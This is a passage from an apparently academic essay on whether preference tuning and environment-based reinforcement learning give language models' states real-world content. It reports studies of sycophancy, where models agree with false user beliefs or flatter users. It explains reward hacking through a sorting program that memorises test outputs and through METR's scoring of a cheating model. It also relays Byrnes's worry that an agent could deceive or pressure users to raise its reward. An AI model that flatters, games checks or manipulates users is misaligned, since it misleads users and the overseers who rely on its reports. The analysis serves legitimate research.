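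Results are similar outside software for a smaller model, although it isn't a base model. *RLCSD* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, already tuned to reason before answering, completed 43.06% of the household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation and fully met 18.4% of the requests in WebShop, a simulated online shop, before it received the paper's training in either environment.

Base models also tend to be inconsistent. With one of the two programs that Qin and colleagues used to connect models to the software task, the older Qwen model fixed 24.20% of the faults in at least one of eight attempts, but it fixed none of them in all eight. The best model in that comparison fixed 82 faults in all eight attempts. One of the two common failures, repeating a command that isn't working, resembles the behavior of the simulated gambler that kept returning to lever 3. A model that treats its last command as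 an expert's will treat the command as evidence that it was the right one. But base models often repeat themselves in ordinary text too, so the repetition may have a simpler cause.

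## Does tuning on human judgements tie success to the facts?

Most people use language models that developers have tuned after pre-training, usually first on examples of good replies to instructions and then on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. These judgements could add a check against the facts that pre-training lacks. A person who knows that swallowed gum leaves the body within days can reject the answer "years", even if most of the web gives it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this kind of tuning as the most straightforward way for a language model's states to come to be about the world.

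### From a verdict to a change in the weights

Preference tuning starts with a rater reading a prompt and choosing between two replies. If the prompt is "How long does swallowed gum stay in the body?", one reply might give the answer as days and the other as years. Developers store the prompt with the preferred and rejected replies.

An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these records in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives each reply a score r, so that preferred replies tend to score higher. They usually assume that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, so equal scores give 0.5 and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring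 replies more likely. A penalty, multiplied by a constant β, keeps the model close to its behaviour before tuning.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. Its loss for one pair is:

−ln σ( β [ ln (p(w)/p₀(w)) − ln (p(l)/p₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred reply and l the rejected one. The model being tuned gives w the probability p(w), and a frozen copy from before tuning gives it p₀(w). The first logarithm measures how much tuning has raised the probability of the preferred reply, and the second does the same for the rejected reply. Their difference is the shift in favour of the preferred reply. Multiplying it by β and applying σ gives a predicted probability that the rater would choose w, and −ln turns this into a penalty, as in next-token training.

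At the start, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the predicted probability is σ(ln 4) = 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. The next gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, each in proportion to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. This factor shrinks as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

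If the reward model fits the human judgements perfectly, RLHF and DPO have the same ideal result. It is the original model with each reply's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from the fact that developers tune models towards norms such as factual accuracy. When raters prefer the accurate reply, training strengthens whatever in the network made that reply more probable. A state that carries information about digestion can help the model answer many differently worded questions on the topic, so training tends to keep it. The state then persists because the information it carried led to accurate answers, as the selection condition requires.

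Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to domains where tuning emphasised accuracy. If raters checked a model's medical answers for accuracy but judged its history answers only on style, the claim would apply only to medicine.

They also suggest that helpfulness and harmlessness, two other common aims of tuning, depend on the world, because advice helps only if it works, and that even instruction tuning might be enough, since following an instruction often requires getting facts right. These extensions are weaker because raters often don't test the answers they judge. A rater who compares two explanations of how to fix a bicycle brake will usually read them without touching a brake, so the verdict depends on which one looks more helpful.

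Grindrod finds it odd that tuning, a fairly marginal procedure, should determine whether a model has content, when pre-training accounts for most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate questions. Simple animals can have states with content, and a system without such states might produce impressive outputs. They accept that if pre-training alone happened to produce exactly the same weights as a tuned model, any states that have content only because of tuning would lack it in the untuned model.

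Their reply doesn't resolve a problem about timing. A model may already have a state that carries information about digestion when tuning begins, because the state helped it predict text. Tuning may only increase that state's influence on the model's answers. That could still give the state a new function, just as feathers first kept animals warm and later acquired a function in flight. But only states whose survival or influence was affected by tuning would gain the new function, and nobody has shown which ones those are.

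### Stored verdicts are passive data too

DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs is as passive as pre-training. In RLHF, the reward model scores replies that the language model has just written, so the language model's outputs change its later training inputs.

Yet RLHF and DPO can use the same human judgements and have the same ideal result. If a model had to act for its states to connect to the world, RLHF should provide a connection that DPO can't. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account it doesn't, because under both methods a state is retained because it contributes to replies that raters judged accurate. If their argument works, the standard used to score replies provides the connection, and the model doesn't need to act.

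RLHF is also a restricted form of activity. A reward model scores replies based on past human verdicts, so a language model can be trained on a thousand of its own new replies about gum without anyone reading them or checking them against what gum does in the stomach. Developers can send the new replies to raters for fresh verdicts, but the model still learns about gum only through what the raters think.

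The DPO formula doesn't tie success to the facts either. Developers could write out each pair as text, add "The rater preferred the first answer", and train a model to predict the word "first". The loss would again be the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded verdict. A model trained this way might predict raters well without changing how it answers questions. DPO, however, computes the predicted verdict from the model's own answer probabilities, so the model has to change its answers to lower the loss. In both cases, the verdict is connected to the facts about digestion only if the rater would have judged differently had digestion worked differently.

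### When most raters are wrong

Suppose raters compare a true answer with a false one on many questions. They prefer the true answer 90% of the time on questions about capital cities, but 30% of the time on questions about popular misconceptions, such as the one about gum.

Let s be the share of verdicts for the true answer and m the factor by which tuning multiplies the odds of the true answer against the false one. When the rater prefers the true answer, the bracket in the DPO loss equals ln m, and otherwise it equals −ln m. The average loss is then:

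−s ln σ(β ln m) − (1 − s) ln σ(−β ln m)

This is a cross-entropy, like the average next-token loss, and it is lowest when the predicted probability matches the recorded frequency, so σ(β ln m) = s. Solving for m gives:

m = [s/(1 − s)]^(1/β)

With β = 1, ideal tuning multiplies the odds of the true answer by 9 (0.9/0.1) for capital cities and by about 0.43 (0.3/0.7) for misconceptions. The table shows the result for a model that starts out undecided, and also for β = 0.1, which is common in practice.

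| Questions | Share of verdicts for the truth | Factor with β = 1 | Probability of the truth afterwards | Factor with β = 0.1 | Probability of the truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 90% | 9 | 0.9 | About 3.5 billion | Almost 1 |
| Misconceptions | 30% | 0.43 | 0.3 | About 0.0002 | About 0.0002 |

With β = 1, an undecided model learns to reproduce the raters' frequencies. With β = 0.1, a 70% majority for the false answer makes the ideal model almost certain of it. Real training normally stops well short of this ideal but moves the model in the same direction. With β = 1, tuning would lower a base model's probability for "days" from 0.2 to about 0.1, making it less accurate about gum.

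DPO therefore copies raters' recorded judgements much as pre-training copies recorded text, and it can exaggerate those judgements. It improves on the text only where the raters are better judges than the writers were. Raters should often be better, since developers can choose people who know the subject and give them time to look things up.

### The fact or the rater's belief

With the same numbers, this training favours an internal state that picks out the answer most raters believe over one that picks out the true answer. Suppose half the pairs are about capital cities and half about misconceptions, β is 1, and the model can only multiply the odds of the answer an internal state picks out by a fixed factor. If the state picks out the true answer, it matches 60% of the verdicts, and the lowest possible average loss is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 before tuning. If it picks out the answer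 most raters believe, it matches 80%, and the loss can fall to 0.500.

A model that can also tell the two kinds of question apart reaches 0.468 whether it tracks the truth and reverses its answer on misconceptions, or tracks what raters believe and applies a weaker factor there, so the loss can't distinguish the two. If every question were about capital cities, the truth and the majority belief would always pick out the same answer. The problem would then be the same as the one about the frog, with the rater's belief in place of the small, dark, moving thing.

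The ICML paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that pre-trained states represent which expressions occur together, and concludes that fine-tuning redirects representation towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of outputs. On this view, fine-tuned states represent more than patterns of words, because a person's belief is a fact about that person. However, representing what people believe about gum is not enough to represent gum itself.

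Millikan's view that the frog's state is about whatever fed frogs supports this conclusion. In tuning, a reply wins the comparison if it matches the rater's belief, whether or not that belief is true, so the belief corresponds to the food in Millikan's example.

A defender can answer that raters don't rely only on their existing opinions. Suppose a rater who has always thought swallowed gum stays in the body for years looks it up in a medical reference and chooses "days". A state that tracked the common belief would have predicted the wrong verdict. If such cases are frequent enough, training favours a state that tracks what raters find when they check. The ICML paper's argument could still be applied here, since the rater did believe "days" by the time she gave her verdict. But her belief changed in response to the facts, which at least lets the facts influence what training keeps.

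Whether raters make the same mistakes also matters. If each rater gets a different tenth of the capital cities wrong, their verdicts have the correct answers in common, and a state that tracks those answers predicts the verdicts more simply than a list of individual mistakes would. If the raters all share one misconception, the shared belief predicts their verdicts better than the correct answer does. Krestnikov's small models showed a similar difference between random and regular errors. The case for saying that a tuned model's states are about the facts is therefore fairly good when raters check their answers and err independently, but poor when they share a mistake.

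### A standard borrowed from the raters

Cojocariu grants that raters care whether an answer is true and that training selects for what they approve of. He objects that, even then, a rater judges text against her own beliefs, and the model receives a number that changes how likely it is to produce similar text, so the connection with the world stays in the rater. The frog itself has the states with content and goes hungry when they are wrong, whereas in preference tuning the model is selected by a standard that the rater supplies.

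He also distinguishes being coupled to a thing from having a history that leads back to it. If the fly disappears, the frog's detector stops firing, but a language model's states don't change when the world does. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because outside is now a deadly vacuum, but the model may keep suggesting a walk outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on what the settlers write. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises the related worry that models have access to truths only through the people who supply their training text and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

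The Mars example shows that the model is out of date, but an outdated state can still be about something. If someone moved the frog to a laboratory where only pellets flew past, it would keep snapping, and on most versions of teleosemantics its state would still be about whatever it was about in the pond. Cojocariu's stronger point is that a settler who forgot about the vacuum would discover the mistake immediately, while the model needs someone to write the correction down.

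People also learn from the verdicts of others. A pupil who has never left Canberra writes that the capital of Poland is Kraków, the teacher marks it wrong, and the pupil learns to write "Warsaw". The mark depended on the teacher's belief, and the teacher may never have been to Poland either. We ordinarily take the pupil's new thought to be about Warsaw rather than the teacher's beliefs, and we don't treat the pupil's connection with Warsaw as merely borrowed from the teacher. If learning from someone else's verdicts ruled out reference, much of what people learn at school would not refer to anything outside the classroom.

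Cojocariu has an answer, because he thinks the order of learning matters. A child encounters cats before she learns the word "cat", and learns "hot" partly by getting burned. The pupil knows what a city is from living in one and can connect the teacher's correction to that knowledge, whereas a language model can connect it only to other text. The comparison with the pupil therefore shows that content can depend on another person's verdict, but not that verdicts could supply all of a system's content. Cojocariu must then explain why some direct encounter has to come first. He says that grounding consists in an organism's lived experience of things, but this is a different theory from teleosemantics, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't accept it.

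### Telling people what they want to hear

A pupil can also get good marks by learning which answers please the teacher. Researchers call a language model sycophantic when it endorses a user's opinion, or flatters the user, at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is useful evidence here because the answer that wins approval differs from the accurate one. If a model changes its answer about how long swallowed gum stays in the body when the user says "I think it stays for years", something other than the facts about digestion is affecting the answer.

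Models often agree with users who are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which simply stating the user's opinion led models from seven families to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. The same paper cites other work which found that models move further towards a user's opinion than the evidence justifies, though some movement is reasonable because the user may know something.

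Preference tuning could produce this behaviour if raters like agreement. In the misconceptions example, the 70% of verdicts for "years" might come from raters siding with a user who has already said "years". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of bias among raters and proves that it predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that such an analysis doesn't show that RLHF always makes models more sycophantic, because the direction of the effect depends on the bias in the comparisons.

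*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias toward agreeing with the user in three collections of human judgements. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena records votes by members of the public, and Community Alignment contains judgements by annotators from five countries. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 replies, it matched the majority of three human graders 92% of the time. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

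| Collection | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections. In two of them, raters favoured agreement more when the user was right about a fact than they did overall, as people who care about accuracy would, and the third shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Approval diverged most clearly from correctness in the Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that a collection full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. As long as the users in the training pairs are right, the verdicts do not distinguish agreeing with the user from saying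 what is true.

A judge's standards can also change how much a model flatters. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model with three billion weights against automated judges. The judges' instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to reward flattery. After 1,000 training steps, the instructions that emphasised these values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 finished models, putting a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without further training.

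But raters may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, and another measured flattery and excessive validation in personal advice. The table gives the range across the three models.

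| Stage | Gave up a correct answer | Flattery in personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.0–78.4% | 41.2–52.9% |
| After instruction tuning | 50.9–60.5% | 74.5–83.9% |
| After preference tuning | 45.1–63.8% | 73.7–87.9% |

When a third test, of whether models echo a user's opinions, is included, preference tuning increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The base models' scores are less certain because Yang and colleagues had to remove many incoherent replies. Tülu 3's developers also took most of their preference judgements from another language model, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of human ratings. Even so, it weakens the simple explanation that models learned to flatter because people rewarded flattery, since much of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to predict text and copy good replies.

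The results also give little support to the argument from post-training. Preference tuning made two of the three models less likely to give up a correct answer, as expected if the verdicts favoured accuracy, but only by five or six percentage points. All three still gave up correct answers in at least 45% of cases. Tuning on the verdicts therefore did not make the models' answers depend mainly on the facts when a user pushed back.

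Training can pass on sycophancy through judgements that have nothing to do with it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes DPO on apparently neutral pairs whose preferred replies came from a sycophantic model. The tuned model became sycophantic too, but did not when the preferred replies came from a non-sycophantic model. The signal was spread so thinly through the data that a normally reliable method for finding the responsible examples failed to filter it out. A rater could therefore prefer the more accurate reply in every pair and still pass on a tendency to agree. Showing that raters rewarded accuracy and that a state survived tuning is not enough to show that the state has the function of tracking facts.

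## What does training in an environment add?

A rater who is wrong about what happens to swallowed gum will keep rewarding the wrong answer, because what actually happens to the gum doesn't affect the rating. In active interaction, training uses the results of the model's actions instead of a rater's opinion, such as whether a program runs or crashes, or whether a robot folds a shirt. This seems like the most direct way to give a model a standard of success that depends on the world, but whether it does so depends on which events the training measures and how.

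### A language model in a grid world

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) trained a language model by having it act in a simulated room. They used a 780-million-parameter version of Flan-T5, which had already learned to follow instructions. The room is a grid with coloured objects in it, and the environment, BabyAI-Text, describes in words what the agent can see.

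At each step, the model received a prompt with the goal, the possible actions, and the last few observations and actions. It could turn left or right, go forward, pick something up, drop it, or toggle something, such as a locked door. Carta and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the goal. The training used the probability the model gave to each action as a continuation of the prompt.

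The tasks ranged from going to an object to finding the right key and unlocking a door, always with eight irrelevant objects in the room. Flan-T5 succeeded in 80% of episodes after 250,000 steps and in 90% after about 600,000. A version that kept only its pre-trained token vectors and started with all its other weights untrained was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. An agent that received the room as symbols instead of sentences, which makes learning easier, reached almost 40%. All of them learned from the same kind of reward, so most of Flan-T5's speed came from what it had already learned from stored text.

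Carta and colleagues then changed the wording of the tests without training the model further. Unfamiliar object names, such as "tree", made no difference, and invented ones, such as "faze dax", lowered success by 13%. Replacing the names of the actions with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", lowered success much more, by 87%, to a rate of 12%. That was still above the 1% the model had managed before its training in the room. In French, the model succeeded at going to an object 2% of the time, while random actions succeed 30% of the time.

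The skill therefore carried over to new things but hardly at all to new words for the agent's own movements. During training, only the phrase "go forward" moved the agent forward, so nothing penalised the network for tying the skill to that phrase.

Carta and colleagues tested what acting had contributed by comparing reinforcement learning with behavioural cloning on the task of going to an object. Each model learned from 400,000 steps.

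| How the model learned | Success with familiar objects | Success with invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in the room | 82% | 74% |
| Copying a program that always succeeds | 73% | 63% |
| Copying the model in the first row | 69% | 70% |

The model that acted did better than the one that copied a perfect expert. Drift is a plausible reason. But the margins of error for the copying models are seven or eight percentage points, so the four-point gap between the first and last rows on invented names may be due to chance.

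Carta and colleagues say their model gained functional grounding, which means that an agent's internal symbols match how an environment works well enough for the agent to predict and control what happens there. A model can have it in one environment and lack it in another, and the environment can be a simulation. Functional grounding is an ability, so behavioural tests can establish it, and Swamp LLM, whose random weights happen to match a trained model's, would have it too. On a teleosemantic theory, referential grounding also requires the right history, which Flan-T5's training in the room seems to provide. If an internal state carried information about where the key was, and training strengthened it because it led the agent to the key, that state meets both conditions, although it would be about a simulated key rather than a physical one.

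### Rewards from a checker

Developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on a much larger scale, mostly in mathematics and programming. A common algorithm, GRPO, makes the model attempt each problem several times. Each attempt gets a reward r, which is 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails, and the attempt's weight in the gradient step is:

(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

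Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and the text of the failures less probable. If all eight attempts fail, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

The leading example in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning with a system that checks proofs.

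A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on what people believe about a theorem. If every textbook repeated the same invalid proof, the checker would still reject it. Running code is a similarly independent test, because whether a program sorts a list correctly depends on what the computer does when it runs the program. Both tests therefore provide a standard outside the stored text, although they cover a rather small part of the world.

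Other verifiable rewards depend on a stored record. For many mathematics problems, the training program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. The training is active because the model produces its own attempts, but if the key contains a mistake, the program rewards that mistake, just as the reward for matching stored text about gum favored "years".

### Learning from outcomes without a reward

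Many environments give no reward. A website, for example, may accept a form without showing whether each field was correct. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models on what the environment returned after their own actions.

The method began with records of experts at work. For each situation in the records, the model proposed several actions that the expert hadn't taken, and a program carried them out and stored the results. If the task was booking a flight, the model might enter an invalid date and get an error message.

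Zhang and colleagues used these results in two ways. In the first, which they call implicit world modelling, the model learned to predict the result of an action in a given situation, and then learned to copy the expert. In the second, self-reflection, the model compared the result of its own action with the result of the expert's, wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and then trained on the explanation together with that action. In a simulated shop, for example, the explanation might be that a $30 red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget.

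The table gives success rates for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters in five of the eight environments.

| Environment | Copying experts only | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
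| Using websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

In all eight environments, both methods beat copying for all three models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Another comparison suggests that the gains came from seeing the outcomes of alternative actions. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, then trained on those explanations, its success rate in the shop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%.

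World modelling uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, but the stored tokens record how the environment responded to the model's own actions. This answers Sutton's objection that next-token prediction has no ground truth about what the world will do in reply. The data also contain interventions. Because the model tries several actions in the same situation, it can learn which differences in the result come from the action.

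The interaction is quite limited, however. The model explores only one step away from the expert's path and does so before the main training, so mistakes that appear only afterwards never enter the data. In self-reflection, the model also treats the expert's choice as correct, so if the expert had bought the wrong shirt, the model would have learned to justify the purchase.

In three of the environments, Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. Models that had first learned from outcomes performed better than those that had only copied experts. Models with neither kind of preparation performed worst, and their training was unstable.

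### Robots that practise

A robot model trained on demonstrations can also improve through its own attempts, but the training has to select which attempts it learns from. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π series, explains that a policy trained only to copy its own past behaviour would keep making the same mistakes.

The company's solution in late 2025 was a method called RECAP. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to teach robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robot attempts a task many times, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. An operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learns from these records to predict how many steps remain until the task is done.

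Comparing successive predictions shows which actions helped. Suppose the value function predicts 60 more steps, the robot works for 10 steps, and the prediction is then 40. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10, so its actions have an advantage of +10. If the new prediction had been 55, the advantage would have been −5. The training program marks each action in the records as "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold. It then trains the model to reproduce all the actions, with the mark as part of the input. When the robot is working, the input always has the positive mark, so the model produces the kind of action that went better than expected.

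Training on the practice data more than doubled the robot's successful completions per hour and roughly halved its failure rate at making espresso and folding varied laundry. Amin and colleagues also tested whether practice could remove a specific fault, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without new demonstrations or corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

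The work has since grown in scale. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) described up to 96 robots that shared one policy and pooled their attempts. The policy started from human demonstrations and corrections, then learned only by copying the robots' own successful attempts. When a robot failed, the program took up to three seconds of its camera images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and trained the policy on those more often.

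The success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in 120 trials on two robots that hadn't contributed any data. Across five tasks, the average rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. Fleet size mattered, since training with only eight robots left the policy worse than it started on two of the tasks. The final policies also beat people operating the same robots remotely by an average of 16.7 percentage points. This shows that a policy can outperform the kind of demonstrator it first learned from, which is hard to do by matching demonstrations alone. Remote control is clumsy, though, so the robots may not pack phones better than human hands do.

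In both projects people still judge the results and reset the scene, so the reward is again a human judgment. But these judges look at the shirt or the box, whereas a rater in preference tuning usually reads a description. They can misperceive what happened, as the greenhouse thermometer misreads the temperature, but they will nearly always label a dropped phone differently from a packed one. If an internal state tracks the phone's position, and training strengthens that state because phones end up in boxes, there is a better case for saying the state is about the phone than text or stored judgments provide.

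Not all robots learn from their own attempts yet. In *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence says its single general model performs as well as models fine-tuned for individual tasks. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), other firms can now upload data, fine-tune its latest models on that data, and run the result on their own robots. The data may include the robots' own attempts, but a customer can also adapt a model from demonstrations alone.

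### Silver and Sutton's programme

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton see results like AlphaProof's as the start of an era in which AI systems learn mostly from their own experience. They argue that human data can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at the most important ones, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the data yet.

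One change they expect is that agents will have long streams of experience. A chatbot typically handles one short exchange and carries little over to the next, whereas a health assistant might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice based on what worked. Besides conversing, the agents would act on the world, for example by running code, operating a telescope or controlling a robot arm in a laboratory.

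Silver and Sutton mainly emphasize the source of the reward. Human raters usually judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. An expert might approve a cake recipe by reading it, but a person who bakes and eats the cake can report whether it was good. Silver and Sutton count that report as a grounded reward even though it comes from a person, because it measures an effect of the agent's action. Other grounded rewards might come from exam results, carbon dioxide levels or the strength of a new material. An agent limited to prejudgement can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

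Silver and Sutton make the same point about reasoning. An agent trained on people's thoughts and expert answers might have explained physical events by spirits 5,000 years ago, and by Newton's mechanics 300 years ago. People got beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think an agent that can't do this will become an "echo chamber" of human knowledge. They also want agents to learn world models that predict the consequences of their actions, and to keep correcting these models.

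Existing systems meet only part of this description. Flan-T5's episodes ended when it reached the key, and people reset the table after each robot attempt. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience isn't new. Reinforcement learning systems have mastered backgammon, Go and many video games, but those were closed problems with precisely defined rewards. The new step would be to apply reinforcement learning to open-ended problems while keeping the breadth that models have gained from human data.

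### A reward from the world may be the wrong reward

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a reward taken from the world may not be the one we want. Suppose a fitness assistant earns reward for the number of steps its user's wristband records. A high count earns the same reward whether the user went for a walk or tied the wristband to a dog. A more capable agent might find ways to raise the count that its designers had not thought to forbid.

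Silver and Sutton expect that a single signal won't be enough. They suggest a second network that chooses and combines signals according to the user's goal, and adjusts the mix when the user reports dissatisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could then steer a large amount of learning from the environment. Byrnes's objection applies here too, because an agent can raise the user's reported satisfaction by deceiving or pressuring the user as well as by helping. He considers it an unsolved problem to design a reward function that would produce an agent with good motives.

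The objection is about safety and doesn't count against reference. An agent that has learned to raise the step count has a standard of success that depends on the world, and its states may well be about wristbands and dogs. But the standard depends on the wrong part of the world. A standard that depends on the world can therefore give a model's states content without making the model accurate or helpful.

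A model can also earn verifiable rewards without doing the task. Suppose it has to write a program that sorts lists, and the checker tests the program on three lists. A program can pass by storing the three correct results and printing the right one, even though it can't sort any other list. If the model's attempts at a real sorting program pass 30% of the time and its stored results always pass, it earns the highest average reward by always storing results.

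METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran into this when it measured a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR was testing the model, not training it, but a training program that used such tasks without detecting the cheating would have reinforced it.

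The problem of the frog also arises in this kind of training. If a model can pass only by sorting lists correctly, a state that tracks the order of a list and a state that tracks what passes the tests lead to the same reward, but the second leads to more reward if the model can pass by cheating. Developers can reduce this difference by testing each program on many lists that the model has never seen. The difference is even smaller in formal mathematics because a correct checker accepts only valid proofs, though the formal statement of a theorem may not match what the mathematician intended.

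### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Every successful case above began with a model that had already learned from human data, which raises the question of whether the later training teaches a model anything new or only makes it do more often what it could already do sometimes.

Researchers study this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

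pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves eight of them 90% of the time but never solves the other two. Its average pass@1 rises from 10% to 72%. But its pass@k can't exceed 80%, while the base model's reaches 81% at k = 16 and almost 100% at k = 100. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

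In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k was large. The base models could also already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities came from the base models and were bounded by them. This is understandable under GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

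However, a high pass@k can exaggerate a base model's ability. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses will include the right answer 63% of the time. A correct answer among many attempts is also of little use unless something can pick it out. A checker can do this for proofs and programs, but most questions have no checker.

Other researchers report the opposite result. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. It reports that the trained model beat its base model across a wide range of k, including on some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model if the problems follow a planned order, or curriculum.

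Suppose, for example, that a hard problem requires two steps, and the base model gets each right once in 1,000 attempts. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so a group of eight attempts will almost never contain a success. If a curriculum of easier problems first teaches the model to get each step right half the time, it will solve the hard problem in a quarter of its attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further.

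Whether the model in this example has gained a new ability depends partly on how we define one. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with enough attempts its pass@k on any problem with a written solution approaches 100%. In that sense, no training can add an ability. By a more practical measure, going from one success in a million to one in four is a new ability. Yue and colleagues' findings are good evidence that the training methods of early 2025 mostly improved reliability, but they don't establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general. AlphaZero, for example, started from random play and found Go strategies that people had never used.

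What training in an environment adds matters less for reference than for capability. Like preference tuning, reinforcement learning could give a new function to a state that the base model already has. For example, it could strengthen a state that tracks whether a program will run, because the programs the model writes using that state do run.

### Outputs that return as training data

Yue and colleagues did find that one method, distillation, gave models new patterns of reasoning by training them on the outputs of a stronger model. Something similar happens without anyone planning it when people post what models write and developers collect it for the next corpus. Each pre-training run is still passive, but over several generations, models' outputs change the data.

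In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Jan Kulveit, Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov argue that language models fit the theory of active inference fairly well, except that they lack a tight loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects. A model's output can enter later training data, but this loop is slow because people must first publish the text and developers must then train another model. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the loop may tighten, and that models might then reduce their prediction error by changing the world.

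When models' outputs enter their successors' training data, this loop can spread errors as easily as facts. Suppose 20% of the texts about swallowed gum give the true answer, a popular chatbot always gives the false one, and each new corpus replaces a random tenth of these texts with the chatbot's answers. The true share falls to 18% after one round and to about 7% after ten. The models' outputs now affect their successors' inputs, but no step tests the answers against real swallowed gum, so the standard of success involves the world no more than it did before.

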